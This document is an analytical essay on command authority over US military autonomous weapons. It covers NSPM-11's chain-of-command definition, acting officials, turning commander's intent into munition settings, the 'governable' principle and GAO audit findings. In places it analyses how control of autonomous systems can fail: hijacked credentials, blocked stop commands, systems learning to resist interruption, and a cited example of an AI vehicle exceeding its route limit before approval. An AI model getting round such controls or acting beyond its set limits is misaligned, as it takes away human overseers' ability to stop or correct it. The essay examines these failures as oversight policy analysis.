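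However, section 161 gives this power to the President, and Hegseth said he was announcing the command "at my direction", according to Yeni Safak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. A Secretary can set up an office or a task force on his own authority but cannot create a combatant command, so the command remains a plan until the President acts. Under the November memorandum's fallback, the Secretary can delegate "available authorities". Section 113 lets him exercise his own powers through others, but not powers that only the President or Congress has.

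Congress can also stop or shape the command through its funding and through the Senate's vote on the four-star commander. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds are supposed to come from a budget reconciliation bill whose passage is in doubt. The deadline for choosing a nominee for commander falls four days after a new Congress convenes with Democratic majorities in both houses, so a Democratic Senate will probably decide whether to confirm the nominee.

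### Supplying drones or ordering strikes

A combatant command can supply forces, fight with them, or do both, and its role determines who may order an attack. If the new command trains a drone unit in Nevada and the Secretary then transfers it to Central Command, the commander of Central Command decides what the unit attacks, and the commander who trained it has no say. If the unit instead stays with the new command and fights under it, the new command's four-star commander can order strikes.

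The command's approved mission seems to be mostly about supply. As Vincent quotes it, the command is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "deliver persistent combat power". The second phrase could mean either handing over drones that are ready to fight or fighting with them.

If the President creates a combatant command, section 164 gives its commander authority over "all aspects of military operations" by the forces assigned to it, unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise. A command meant only as a supplier could therefore order strikes unless the President or the Secretary expressly removed that power, or the Secretary assigned it no forces that could fight. A President can also combine the two roles, as the 2018 order for Space Command did. It made the command a provider and trainer of space forces and gave it the general responsibilities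 of any combatant command. An order creating the drone command should be more specific about who may order attacks.

Even a command that only supplied drones could affect how they fight. It might write the software, keep the access codes and send updates to drones that other commanders were using in combat. Directive 3000.09 would require a new review if an update substantially changed a weapon's algorithms or targets. But neither the directive nor section 164 specifies whether the supplier may install an update during another commander's operation.

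### What NSPM-11 means by the chain of command

The President defined "chain of command" for AI systems in section 6(e) of NSPM-11, the White House memorandum, though Congress never has. The chain is a "properly designated" line of individuals who exercise power for a "lawful objective". The definition uses the phrase "authority, direction, and control" for their power, as section 113 does for the Secretary's power.

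In the definition, "individuals" are particular people, which would seem to exclude software as a link in the chain of command. "Properly designated" makes their authority depend on how they came to hold their posts. A Secretary who resigns, for example, drops out of the succession. "Lawful objective" requires the chain's purpose to be lawful.

That last condition can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, officials who pursue an unlawful objective are not acting as a chain of command, so a system designed to respect the chain would have no reason to obey them. On the looser reading, the condition only describes what chains of command normally do, and a subordinate system should still follow its superiors. The looser reading seems more natural in a definition, since the drafters could have expressly limited obedience to lawful orders.

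Even the stricter reading would leave a gap, because it concerns the objective and not the order. Retaking a town may be a lawful objective, but shelling its hospital to do so may be a crime, and a system that checked only the objective would carry out the order to shell it.

The definition matters mainly because of section 3(a), under which the Secretary must update Directive 3000.09 so that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The definition does not change who holds legal power, because section 7 preserves any authority that the law gives to a department or its head, and a presidential memorandum could not override section 162 in any case. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that NSPM-11 places accountability for AI with the military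 chain of command and not with outside regulators. Who belongs to that chain therefore matters more, but the memorandum does not specify who decides whether somebody is "properly designated".

### An acting secretary of doubtful validity

Acting officials are common at the Pentagon. On 1 October 2026 Adam Telle, the acting Secretary of the Army, issued the Army's guidance on Project Agincourt, which calls for a new Army command for autonomous systems and faster fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles. If an acting Army secretary's appointment were invalid, that could cast doubt on his orders to reorganize units or buy equipment. It would not directly affect orders to attack, because the Army secretary is not in the chain of command that gives them.

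An acting Secretary of Defense is in the chain of command. Under section 132 of title 10, the deputy takes over when the Secretary dies, resigns or cannot do the job. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 also lets the President choose certain other officials to fill many vacant posts temporarily. The Act applies when an officer "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable" to serve, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes an officer the President has dismissed.

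Suppose the President dismisses the Secretary, passes over the deputy and names another official as acting secretary. The acting secretary then orders Central Command, on his own initiative, to send autonomous drones against a militia. This order rests entirely on his authority as acting secretary, so the doubt about his appointment matters. It would hardly matter if the President had given the order himself, since he may bypass the Secretary.

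A court might eventually decide whether an official whose appointment is disputed had any authority. In November 2020 a federal judge ruled that Chad Wolf had not lawfully been acting Secretary of Homeland Security when he restricted an immigration program that July, and that the restrictions were invalid. Courts sometimes uphold the acts of an official whose appointment was defective because other people had relied on those acts. Either way, the ruling comes months later, too late to undo an airstrike.

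That evening, the President and his lawyers decide who is acting secretary, and the commander who receives the order must decide whether to believe them. He can call the department's general counsel, ask the White House to confirm the order, or find a reason to wait until morning. If software took his place and checked only credentials, whoever had registered the new secretary in the system would effectively make the decision. That person would probably be a security administrator working from a personnel notice, with no reason to think about the Vacancies Act.

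### A disputed presidency

NSPM-11 traces the chain of command back to "our democratic process", so who heads it depends on who won the election. The Twentieth Amendment ends a President's term at noon on 20 January, even if people still disagree about the successor. On 12 January 2021, after Trump had disputed his defeat, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the armed forces a memorandum stating that Joe Biden would become commander in chief on the 20th. The memorandum cited the decisions of the states, the courts and Congress. The Chiefs had no command authority with which to choose the winner themselves.

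That worked because the people in the chain could read a memorandum and act on it. Drones that took orders only from their own unit would not have needed a record of who was President. But if they accepted orders issued directly with a presidential credential, somebody would have had to transfer the credential at noon, and each side in a dispute would have wanted to control that person.

A dispute about a President's health could be harder to settle, because power might change hands twice within weeks. Under section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the Vice President and a majority of the cabinet can declare the President unable to serve, and the Vice President immediately becomes Acting President. If the President replies that he is fit, the Vice President and a cabinet majority have four days to contest this. If they do, Congress has about three weeks to decide, and the President gets his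 powers back unless two-thirds of each house votes that he is unable to serve.

Under the usual reading, which the drafters' statements support, the Vice President stays in charge during the four days. But under the amendment's wording, the President "shall resume" his powers unless the others object in time. A President who wanted to issue orders could claim that his reply had restored his powers at once, and he would still be living in the White House, with codes that might still work.

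The Secretary of Defense would be in an especially awkward position because he is one of the cabinet members who vote on whether the President is fit, and he also takes orders directly from the President. It is unclear whether an acting secretary's vote would count. Commanders could put off non-urgent decisions until Congress had decided, but autonomous forces already in combat might need new orders within hours, and somebody would have to choose whose orders to send them.

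## How does a commander's intent become instructions for a machine?

Even when the right person gives an order, somebody has to turn it into settings that an autonomous weapon can use. This is difficult because armies train their officers to leave most of the detail out of their orders.

The US Army calls its way of giving orders mission command. Under its manual, *Mission Command* (2019), an order should tell subordinates what result to achieve and leave the method to them. The commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and the result wanted, is central to this approach. Commanders write it themselves and keep it to a brief paragraph at most, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it.

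The approach, known as *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", comes from Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers came to think that officers in the field often knew more about a battle than the general staff did and should be free to act on what they saw. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, limited his orders to the main objective and each unit's mission. The German drill regulations adopted the method in 1888.

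One of the manual's American examples is a letter from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources, but left the plan to him. Sherman replied six days later with a plan, and showed that he understood how his campaign served Grant's by adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant.

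Subordinates may also depart from the wording of an order to serve its purpose, and sometimes they have to. A lieutenant should follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation. If she has time, she reports the change and recommends what to do. If she cannot reach her commander, the manual says she "must depart" from her orders, within the limits of his intent.

The subordinate must be competent and must share her commander's understanding of the situation, which comes from common doctrine, schooling and exercises. The two must also trust each other, since she will take fewer risks if she expects him to abandon her when one goes wrong. She answers to him for how she uses her authority, and he remains responsible for what she does. The Army has found these conditions hard to meet even with people. An analysis of 52 student research projects, described in War Room, the Army War College's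 online journal, identified bureaucratic routines at home bases as one obstacle.

### Six settings for a bridge

Suppose a brigade is retreating and needs the rest of the night to get its last vehicles away. Its commander orders a battalion to "deny the enemy this crossing until dawn". A lieutenant with thirty soldiers could work from that sentence and the reason for it. But the battalion has only a dozen loitering munitions that select their own targets, and an operator who can watch them while the radio link works. The staff might translate the order like this:

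| Setting | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target classes | Tanks, armored carriers and bridge-laying vehicles | Enemy soldiers who cross on foot or in stolen trucks |
| Area | The bridge and 500 meters of road on the enemy's side | A ford 800 meters upstream |
| Time limit | 22:00 to 05:40 | Whether the brigade has got away |
| Civilian harm | No attack if sensors detect a civilian vehicle or anyone on foot within 150 meters of the target | How much the particular target matters |
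| Abort conditions | The operator's command, loss of navigation, or a target leaving the area | Whether breaking off would expose the brigade |
| Asking the operator | When identification is doubtful or civilians are near; no attack without an answer in 60 seconds | What the operator would have said |

The machine's instructions leave out the purpose of the order. If the brigade gets away by 03:00, there is no reason left to kill anyone at the bridge, but the munitions will keep attacking for more than two hours. If the brigade is late, the munitions will still stop at 05:40, while enemy tanks drive across. The lieutenant, unlike the munitions, could also deny the crossing without hitting any vehicles, for example by blocking the bridge with a wrecked truck.

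A careful staff would fix some of this, perhaps by adding the ford to the search area and arranging a signal for when the brigade is safe. But the Prussians developed mission command for situations nobody had foreseen, which such fixes can't cover.

Armed forces have standard permissions they could reuse for machines. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes the weapons control statuses, which air defense crews and ground commanders already know. "Weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defense or on a specific order, "weapons tight" only at targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything not positively identified as friendly. At the bridge, a commander could tighten the status as civilians approached. But the statuses regulate how sure the shooter must be about a target, so the staff would still have to convey why the bridge matters.

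The settings also don't record who is entitled to change them. The Army's manual defines command and control as the exercise of authority by a "properly designated commander", and NSPM-11 similarly refers to a properly designated succession. If the battalion commander lost his post at midnight, the lieutenant could ask the new commander whether the order still stood, but the munitions would keep the old settings until somebody with access changed them. The lieutenant also knows the intent of the commanders one and two levels above her, so she would question an order to destroy the bridge while the brigade's rearguard was still on the far side, because it would defeat the purpose of the whole operation.

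### The refugees arrive

At 02:15 about two hundred people come down the road from the enemy's side, some walking and some on tractors. Two enemy armored carriers are driving among them.

The sensors detect people within 150 meters of the carriers, so the munitions hold their fire and send a request to the operator. The enemy is jamming the radio, and no answer comes within 60 seconds. The munitions do not attack, and the carriers cross with the refugees. The settings worked exactly as the staff wrote them, but the order failed. An enemy who worked out the rule might be able to protect his next column by driving civilians ahead of it, although this would be a war crime.

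Changing the default so that silence from the operator meant permission would be worse, because the munitions would attack the carriers in the middle of the crowd. With a smaller safety distance, the munitions would spare some refugees and kill others. Any safety distance also protects only those the sensors recognize as people, and at night the sensors might miss a family lying under blankets on a trailer.

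The law of war forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage changes during the night, as the brigade gets away, and it is greater for a bridge-laying vehicle than for one carrier. The distance setting is fixed, so it doesn't account for these differences. A cautious distance may keep the munitions within the law, but it would also prevent many attacks that the law allows.

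The lieutenant would have more choices. She could send soldiers to stop the column, wave the refugees off the road and wait for a gap around the carriers. She could let everyone across and warn the brigade that two carriers were coming. She might also panic, as soldiers at checkpoints have done when they mistook families in cars for attackers and shot at them. Her advantage is that she can do things nobody listed beforehand, though she will not always do them well.

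### Stop, ask or improvise

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot stay within its intended limits to end the engagement or request input from the operator. Because the radio is jammed, the munitions at the bridge cannot reach the operator, so they must end the engagement.

If the lieutenant loses contact and the plan no longer works, the department requires her to act on her own understanding of its purpose. The munition must break off its attack if it loses contact and cannot stay within its limits. This difference is sensible as long as the weapon has no good way to judge when an exception serves the plan's purpose, but it means the commander cannot count on an autonomous weapon to rescue a plan that has gone wrong.

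The directive's rule also depends on somebody setting the right limits. If the staff had entered only a time and an area, an attack on the carriers at 02:15 would have satisfied both. The commander surely did not intend to kill refugees, and the directive's phrase "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" is broad enough to cover their presence. But a munition can apply that phrase only after engineers and staff officers turn it into something sensors can measure.

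### Research on stating intent to machines

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that commanders should treat capable machines much as they treat human subordinates. In their fictional example, an uncrewed ground vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier offers the commander three routes. He chooses a partly covered one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey.

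A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the report partway through the detour and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a person.

The story is plausible for an ambulance, but if the vehicle had been a weapon and the 5 percent had limited its search area, the same behavior would have broken the rule in Directive 3000.09. The story also doesn't test whether a machine could do this reliably, because its ending was invented. The paper acknowledges that a real system would need the intent in a form that a machine can act on. It adds that research on shared understanding between people and robots has measured only the people's understanding, and that nobody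 has settled what a machine's understanding would consist of.

Experiments have so far dealt with simpler tasks. In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) built software that turns spoken or written commands into behavior trees for a swarm of robots. Behavior trees are branching plans of conditions and actions. A filter screens each command for safety, a language model writes the plan, and a conventional program checks the plan against a list of permitted actions. They tested eleven fairly small open models, each with zero, one or two worked examples, and concluded that such models can produce useful plans when the surrounding software checks their output.

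The list of permitted actions is a sensible safeguard because it prevents the swarm from carrying out a dangerous, unlisted maneuver that the model generates. It also limits what an order can achieve. If nobody has listed "warn the people on the road", the swarm at the bridge will not do it, however well the commander explains his purpose.

*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) describes a trial of six language models on four drone-swarm missions, with objectives stated in ordinary language. The models needed strictly defined software tools to run long missions reliably, and most did better with planning tools made for the task. Smaller and faster models struggled to sustain long missions without extra support. This matters for the bridge because a cheap munition cut off from its base could probably carry only a small model.

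*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports another simulation, in which 22 models flew drones on a set of missions. Most models managed takeoff, surveys and the return to the launch point nearly every time, though cheaper models did worse at uploading a mission and returning from a long distance. Two missions tested safety, and in one of them a model passed if either layer of the system prevented a dangerous flight. That is a reasonable way to score the whole system, but a pass does not show that the language model recognized the danger.

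These results suggest that a commander will soon be able to state routine drone missions in plain language. They are weak evidence about the refugee case, where the machine must recognize that the situation has changed the meaning of the order. Jensen and Kwon (2025) write in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* that a soldier could state intent to a swarm if the algorithm had "a common set of contextual reference points" with the soldier. They want the Army to collect such reference points as data from exercises and wargames. It is still unclear whether this data would prepare a machine for a crowd that no exercise included.

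### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Humans currently initiate actions, according to the revised joint targeting publication of April 2026. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the publication predicts that AI will start initiating them under human monitoring, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The publication also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

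The publication also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area and for compliance with the law of war. The publication calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that involve AI but does not provide them. Outsiders cannot check the wording because the newest public edition dates from 2018.

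The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but did not say which decisions are critical. At the bridge, the staff makes its decisions before 22:00, and a munition selects a particular tank hours later. An official could call the staff's decisions the critical ones and truthfully say that humans made them. The department also said that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That assurance is firmer, because a munition that selected its own tank would plainly contradict it.

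Monitoring may also be a weak form of control. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that an AI's request for approval of a strike comes far too late. The operator at the bridge would have 60 seconds to decide from a grainy picture. They propose building the commander's intent and the operational limits into the system from the start, so that these govern its behavior continuously. That would help against jamming and short deadlines, but it makes the original translation of intent into instructions even more important, because people may be unable to correct it later.

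Another problem is that two sides whose systems react to each other at machine speed could escalate a fight before anyone understood what was happening. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, published by INSS, the National Defense University's research institute, says human commanders are valuable partly because they can slow things down.

### Detailed orders or mission orders?

Some principles of mission command may suit machines, so machines do not necessarily need detailed orders that specify the method as well as the result. In a 2020 paper, the security scholar Robert Bunker examined how well these principles suit armed robots. The Association of the United States Army reports that he wrote that mission command is "solely focused on humans waging war" and that machines lack morals and emotions. Yet according to a table by Hepworth and colleagues, he thought that the principles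 of competence and risk acceptance applied to machines. He gave a mixed verdict on commander's intent, mission orders and initiative, and ruled out mutual trust.

The Army's own manual tells commanders to consider trust, training, shared understanding and legal and ethical ambiguity when deciding how much freedom to allow. Most of these factors favor tight control in cases such as a munition above a bridge full of refugees.

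Hepworth and colleagues reply that close control fails in the conditions for which armies want autonomy. Constant supervision needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and it slows the machine to the speed of its supervisor. They change Bunker's mixed verdict on commander's intent to a plain yes, though they agree with him about mutual trust. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* warns that human forces may also come under closer control, as networks and faster warfare draw tactical decisions up to the political or strategic level. Auftragstaktik, by contrast, centralizes only the intent, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*.

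Detailed orders do break down when the link does, as the reply says. But that doesn't show that a machine would improvise well, and the revised verdict rests largely on a story in which one did. For now, it seems better to divide the order. A machine can have wide freedom to choose its route, its search pattern and which drone goes first, because mistakes there usually do little harm. Choosing whom to attack needs strict limits and a default of holding fire, even if this sometimes lets two carriers cross a bridge.

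*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues for extending mission command to machines, but not for letting them use force. In it, an Air Force cyber officer describes the dozens of AI agents he runs at home as a hobby, mainly to find cheap computer hardware. He gives them his intent and lets them work when he is out of reach. He wants the Pentagon to try this with intelligence and cyber units but to "hold the line before kinetic force", meaning physical attacks.

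Nichols's main worry is accountability. If a lieutenant misuses her authority, the Army can retrain, dismiss or punish her. If an agent fails, the commander can only withdraw it, and Nichols argues that its share of the blame then falls on the commander. The Army already holds commanders responsible for what their subordinates do, but the commander at the bridge would be answering alone for a choice made hours after his last instruction, possibly by a munition he could no longer reach.

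## Does the "governable" principle guard against malfunction or against illegitimate orders?

A commander who has lost contact with a munition cannot switch it off either. When the link works, US policy relies on a principle called "governable", the last of five ethical principles for AI that Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted on 21 February 2020. The Defense Department must design AI to fulfill its intended functions and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. The five principles apply in combat and outside it, according to *A Closer Look*, an article by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which coordinated the department's work on them. NATO adopted its own version of the principles in 2021.

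The principle's scope depends on the word "unintended". The word covers a drone that attacks the wrong truck by mistake, but not one that attacks a crowded market on its commander's orders, because the commander intended the attack.

### What changed between the proposal and the principle

The Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the department's leaders, proposed the principle in its *AI Principles* in October 2019, after a 15-month study that consulted more than 100 experts. Esper kept all five of the Board's principles but reworded this one. The right-hand column below follows the text in AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and Directive 3000.09 has repeated that wording almost exactly since 2023.

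| | Board's proposal, 2019 | Adopted text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the commitment | Systems "should" have these features | The department "will" design them in |
| What the system must detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Who or what stops the system | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
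| When | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

The Board's wording, "human or automated", already allowed an automatic cut-off with no button for a person, so cutting the phrase changed less than it might seem to. The adopted principle doesn't specify who or what stops the system. For weapons, the directive's separate rule on operators' controls fills part of that gap.

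The word "escalatory" reflected a fear, described in the supporting document for the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, that AI systems on opposing sides might react to each other faster than leaders could find a political way out. The Board pointed to stock exchanges, where "circuit breakers" halt trading when prices hit a set limit. It suggested that the department might similarly cap the force a system may use, disconnect some AI systems from one another, or require "layered authorizations" for certain operations. The cut removed the only example of what worried the Board, but it did not narrow the principle, because "or other behavior" already covered everything else.

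The Board also considered whether to demand that the department be able to disable every AI system completely, and decided against it. The military may already use conventional systems that it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, and the Board thought a stricter standard for AI could constrain the military. In the same footnote, the Board called it "not unreasonable" to worry about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands".

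The Board was worried about machines that stop obeying. Its explanation of the principle lists several ways a system can fail, including enemy manipulation, changes the system makes to itself, and breakdowns between people and machines. It recommends designs that isolate a failing system or let an operator interrupt it safely. A system that keeps learning is difficult to interrupt because it may learn the wrong lessons from being stopped. The Board cited work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong suggesting that such systems can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions. But the explanation does not discuss a machine that works properly and obeys a commander who is breaking the law.

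### Whose intention counts?

The principle doesn't specify whose intention makes behavior "unintended". It could be that of the engineers who designed the system, the operator who activated it, the commander who ordered its use, or the department as a whole. They usually want the same thing, but the omission matters a great deal when one of them wants something the others don't.

Two definitions in the Department of Defense directive help answer this question, though neither was written to explain the principle. An "unintended engagement" is a use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US military operations. This includes collateral damage (harm to people and things other than the target) beyond what is "consistent with the law of war, ROE [rules of engagement], and commander's intent."

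The main part of this definition depends on what people intended. It includes the law of war only as one limit on collateral damage. The definition also doesn't specify whose intent counts when a commander and an operator disagree. If the commander wants to hit a building and the operator does not, the attack could be called either intended or unintended.

The directive defines a "failure" as an actual or perceived loss of "intended functionality", or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". It lists human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy cyber-attacks among the causes. The list is open-ended, but everything on it stops a weapon from working properly.

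Under this definition, a drone's refusal of an order to attack a market might count as a failure, because the drone would not have performed as its commander intended. Its designers could reply that it had performed as designed, but only if they had deliberately built in the refusal.

### "Controllability" and "steerability"

The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, requires AI for national security to be "steerable, and controllable". Its definitions of these terms do not use the word "unintended".

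Controllability, meaning the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", is broader than the governable principle. A system might need correction because its commander gave an unlawful order, even if it was doing exactly what the commander wanted. But the memorandum does not specify who decides when correction is needed, and the commander might be the person monitoring the system.

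Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives". The definition does not require the objectives to be lawful or the person setting them to have any authority. Greater steerability would help an impostor with the right password as much as it would help a lawful commander.

The same passage of NSPM-11 requires agencies to assure that their AI systems operate in accordance with applicable laws, policies and guidance. This goes further than the governable principle, which does not mention law. However, the duty falls on the agencies, and the memorandum does not specify what a system should do when the person controlling it orders something illegal. An agency could try to comply by training its staff and relying on them to give only lawful orders.

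### Four cases

Suppose a group of armed drones patrols an area and selects its own targets. An operator watches them and has a working stop button.

| Case | What happens | Is the behavior "unintended"? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | The drones mistake a combine harvester for a rocket launcher | Yes |
| Takeover by an outsider | An enemy hacker sends the drones against a US fuel depot | Yes |
| Unlawful order | A colonel with full authority orders an attack on a market to punish a town | Not on the directive's definitions, if the drones do as he wishes |
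| Dismissed official | An official who lost his post that morning orders an attack with a password that still works | It depends on whose intention counts |

The principle works best in the case of the sensor error. The engineers, the operator and the colonel all wanted the drones to attack launchers and leave farm machinery alone. The attack on the machinery is therefore an unintended engagement, and the drones have failed to perform as intended. The principle requires a way to stop them, but the operator still has to notice the mistake before they fire.

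In the hacker's case, the definition of failure expressly includes enemy cyber-attacks, and the directive separately requires protection against "unauthorized parties". But a hacker who controls the drones may also be able to block the stop command. The governable principle requires the ability to deactivate a system but does not require a separate channel for the stop command. Whether that command works after a takeover therefore depends on the directive's rules on cybersecurity and tampering.

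When the colonel orders the attack on the market, the drones do not malfunction. They identify the market correctly and hit the people he wants them to hit. The attack is a war crime, but the people in the market are its intended targets, so the main part of the definition of unintended engagement does not cover them.

The answer is less certain if the colonel's target is instead a single militia truck parked in the market, and he accepts that forty civilians will die. The law of war forbids the attack if that harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The definition can be read as requiring collateral damage to satisfy all three limits (the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent), which would make such an attack an unintended engagement even though he foresaw the deaths. But the clause begins with "including", which suggests that it only gives an example of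 force that commanders did not intend. The first reading would also cover excessive harm around a lawful target but leave out a deliberate massacre, which can hardly be what the drafters wanted.

The dismissed official's case is harder still. He is no longer a commander, and the people who do command the drones never chose his target, so there is a good argument that the attack is unintended. But the drones worked as designed when they accepted a valid password. The directive's glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", without requiring that the person have any authority to operate it. Read literally, this makes both the official and the hacker operators. A sensible lawyer would reject that result, but she would have to rely on the directive's purpose.

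The official may also be able to shut the drones down. If his successor sends them to defend a base, the official could ground them with his old password. The principle requires the department to be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves, but it includes no safeguard against someone deactivating one that is working properly.

### Could the other rules stop an illegitimate order?

A defender of the current rules could fairly object that the "governable" principle shouldn't be read in isolation. The "responsible" principle requires department personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and makes them responsible for how they use AI. Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war. A stop button also works whatever the reason for pressing it, so if one office orders attacks and a different office can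 deactivate the drones, the second office can stop an unlawful attack by the first.

This could work in the market case. The operator has her own duty to follow the law of war, and soldiers have long had a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, so she should not launch the drones. If the colonel launches them himself, his general's headquarters might still be able to stop them in flight.

The word "commanders" in the definition of unintended engagement also supports this reading. The general is a commander too, and he never intended to attack a market, so from his point of view the drones' behavior is unintended and he has good reason to deactivate them.

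However, the general can act only if he finds out in time and has a control that the colonel cannot block. The directive requires neither. It requires controls for trained operators, and it would allow the same small unit to launch the drones and hold the only means of stopping them. If the colonel were also the operator, the rules would rely on him to stop his own misuse of the drones.

The argument from "commanders" also gets weaker the higher the order comes from. If the Secretary of Defense orders the attack, only the President can overrule him. If the President orders it, there is no higher commander whose contrary intention could make the attack unintended. One could still appeal to the intention of the department, whose policy is to follow the law of war. But an official would then have to switch the system off against the President's wishes, and every official in the chain of command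 works for the President.

The "responsible" principle helps even less against the dismissed official. The Defense Innovation Board had written that "human beings" should exercise judgment and remain responsible, while the adopted text refers to "DoD personnel". Once the official has left the department, he is no longer one of its personnel, so the principle does not apply to him. It still applies to the staff who should have canceled his password, but sets no deadline for doing so.

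Esper's text also dropped "outcomes" from what people remain responsible for. This probably matters less, since an officer who is responsible for using a weapon can hardly deny responsibility for what it does. In any case, people are often held responsible only after an attack. The Board's explanation includes holding service members to account for violations of the law of war once the fighting has ended. The threat of trial may deter the colonel, but it cannot stop drones he has already launched.

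The Defense Innovation Board made a suggestion that would help more. In explaining its "traceable" principle, it wrote that the department might increasingly need logs of users' access and authorities and, for some systems, records of who used them and why. Comparing such a log with an up-to-date list of office-holders would show that the dismissed official's password had been used. The principle itself mentions auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but not access.

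A separate office with its own off switch would protect against more of these cases than any of the existing wording does. But the office could stop a lawful attack that was protecting troops under fire, either by mistake or because its chief disagreed with the war. The department would need to decide who could overrule the office, and how quickly.

### Do the principles bind anyone in practice?

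On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on how the Pentagon applies its principles. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the auditors surveyed ten officials about ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. The projects identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions, among other tasks.

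The survey covered six "tenets" developed from the ethical principles, which the Deputy Secretary set out in a Department of Defense (2021) memorandum. Most officials reported taking at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with them, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations.

Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. This is most directly relevant to the governable principle, because an operator will not know to switch off a system if nobody has noticed it misbehaving.

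Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are across the department. The officials were also describing their own work, and some of the projects were at an early stage, when gaps are normal. Still, the officials had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ. The ethical principles have a stronger formal basis for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 incorporates them and the senior review covers them. A planning tool outside the directive does not go through that senior review.

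Under the directive, reviewers must also check that weapons are consistent with the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan for putting the principles into practice. The GAO found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

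The directive also makes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, together with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, responsible for turning a word like "governable" into something engineers can test. The officer's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured.

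A working council meant to coordinate the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. When it resumed, it still had no charter defining its members' duties or how often it should meet. The GAO warned that without a charter the council could lapse again, leaving the department unable to quickly resolve problems such as inconsistent interpretations of its guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Interpretations could easily differ on whose intention makes a drone's behavior "unintended". One program might test only whether a drone follows its operator's instructions, while another also tests whether it rejects instructions from someone who has lost the authority to give them.

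The department's leaders have made speed the priority. According to KJZZ, Hegseth said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The department agreed with the GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but as of 22 October it had done neither.

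## What happens to the duty to refuse unlawful orders when a machine carries them out?

Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, makes it a crime to willfully disobey a superior officer's lawful command, with death as the maximum penalty in wartime. Article 92 punishes failure to obey other lawful orders and regulations. Both articles cover only lawful orders, so an operator who refuses an unlawful order to launch drones at a market commits no offense under either.

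But the operator refuses at her own risk, because military courts presume that orders are lawful. Judge Brosman's court considered this presumption in the case of a soldier who claimed the drill he was ordered to do was an illegal punishment. Under the traditional rule, a defendant needs "clear and convincing evidence" that the order was unlawful, unless it was "palpably illegal on its face". During the Vietnam War, Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* reported that this defense rarely succeeded.

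A sincere belief that an order is illegal doesn't protect a soldier who refuses it. In 1995 Michael New, an Army specialist, refused to wear a United Nations uniform for a deployment to Macedonia. The military judge ruled that the order was lawful, told the jury so, and treated the legality of the deployment as a political question that he had no power to decide. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld New's conviction.

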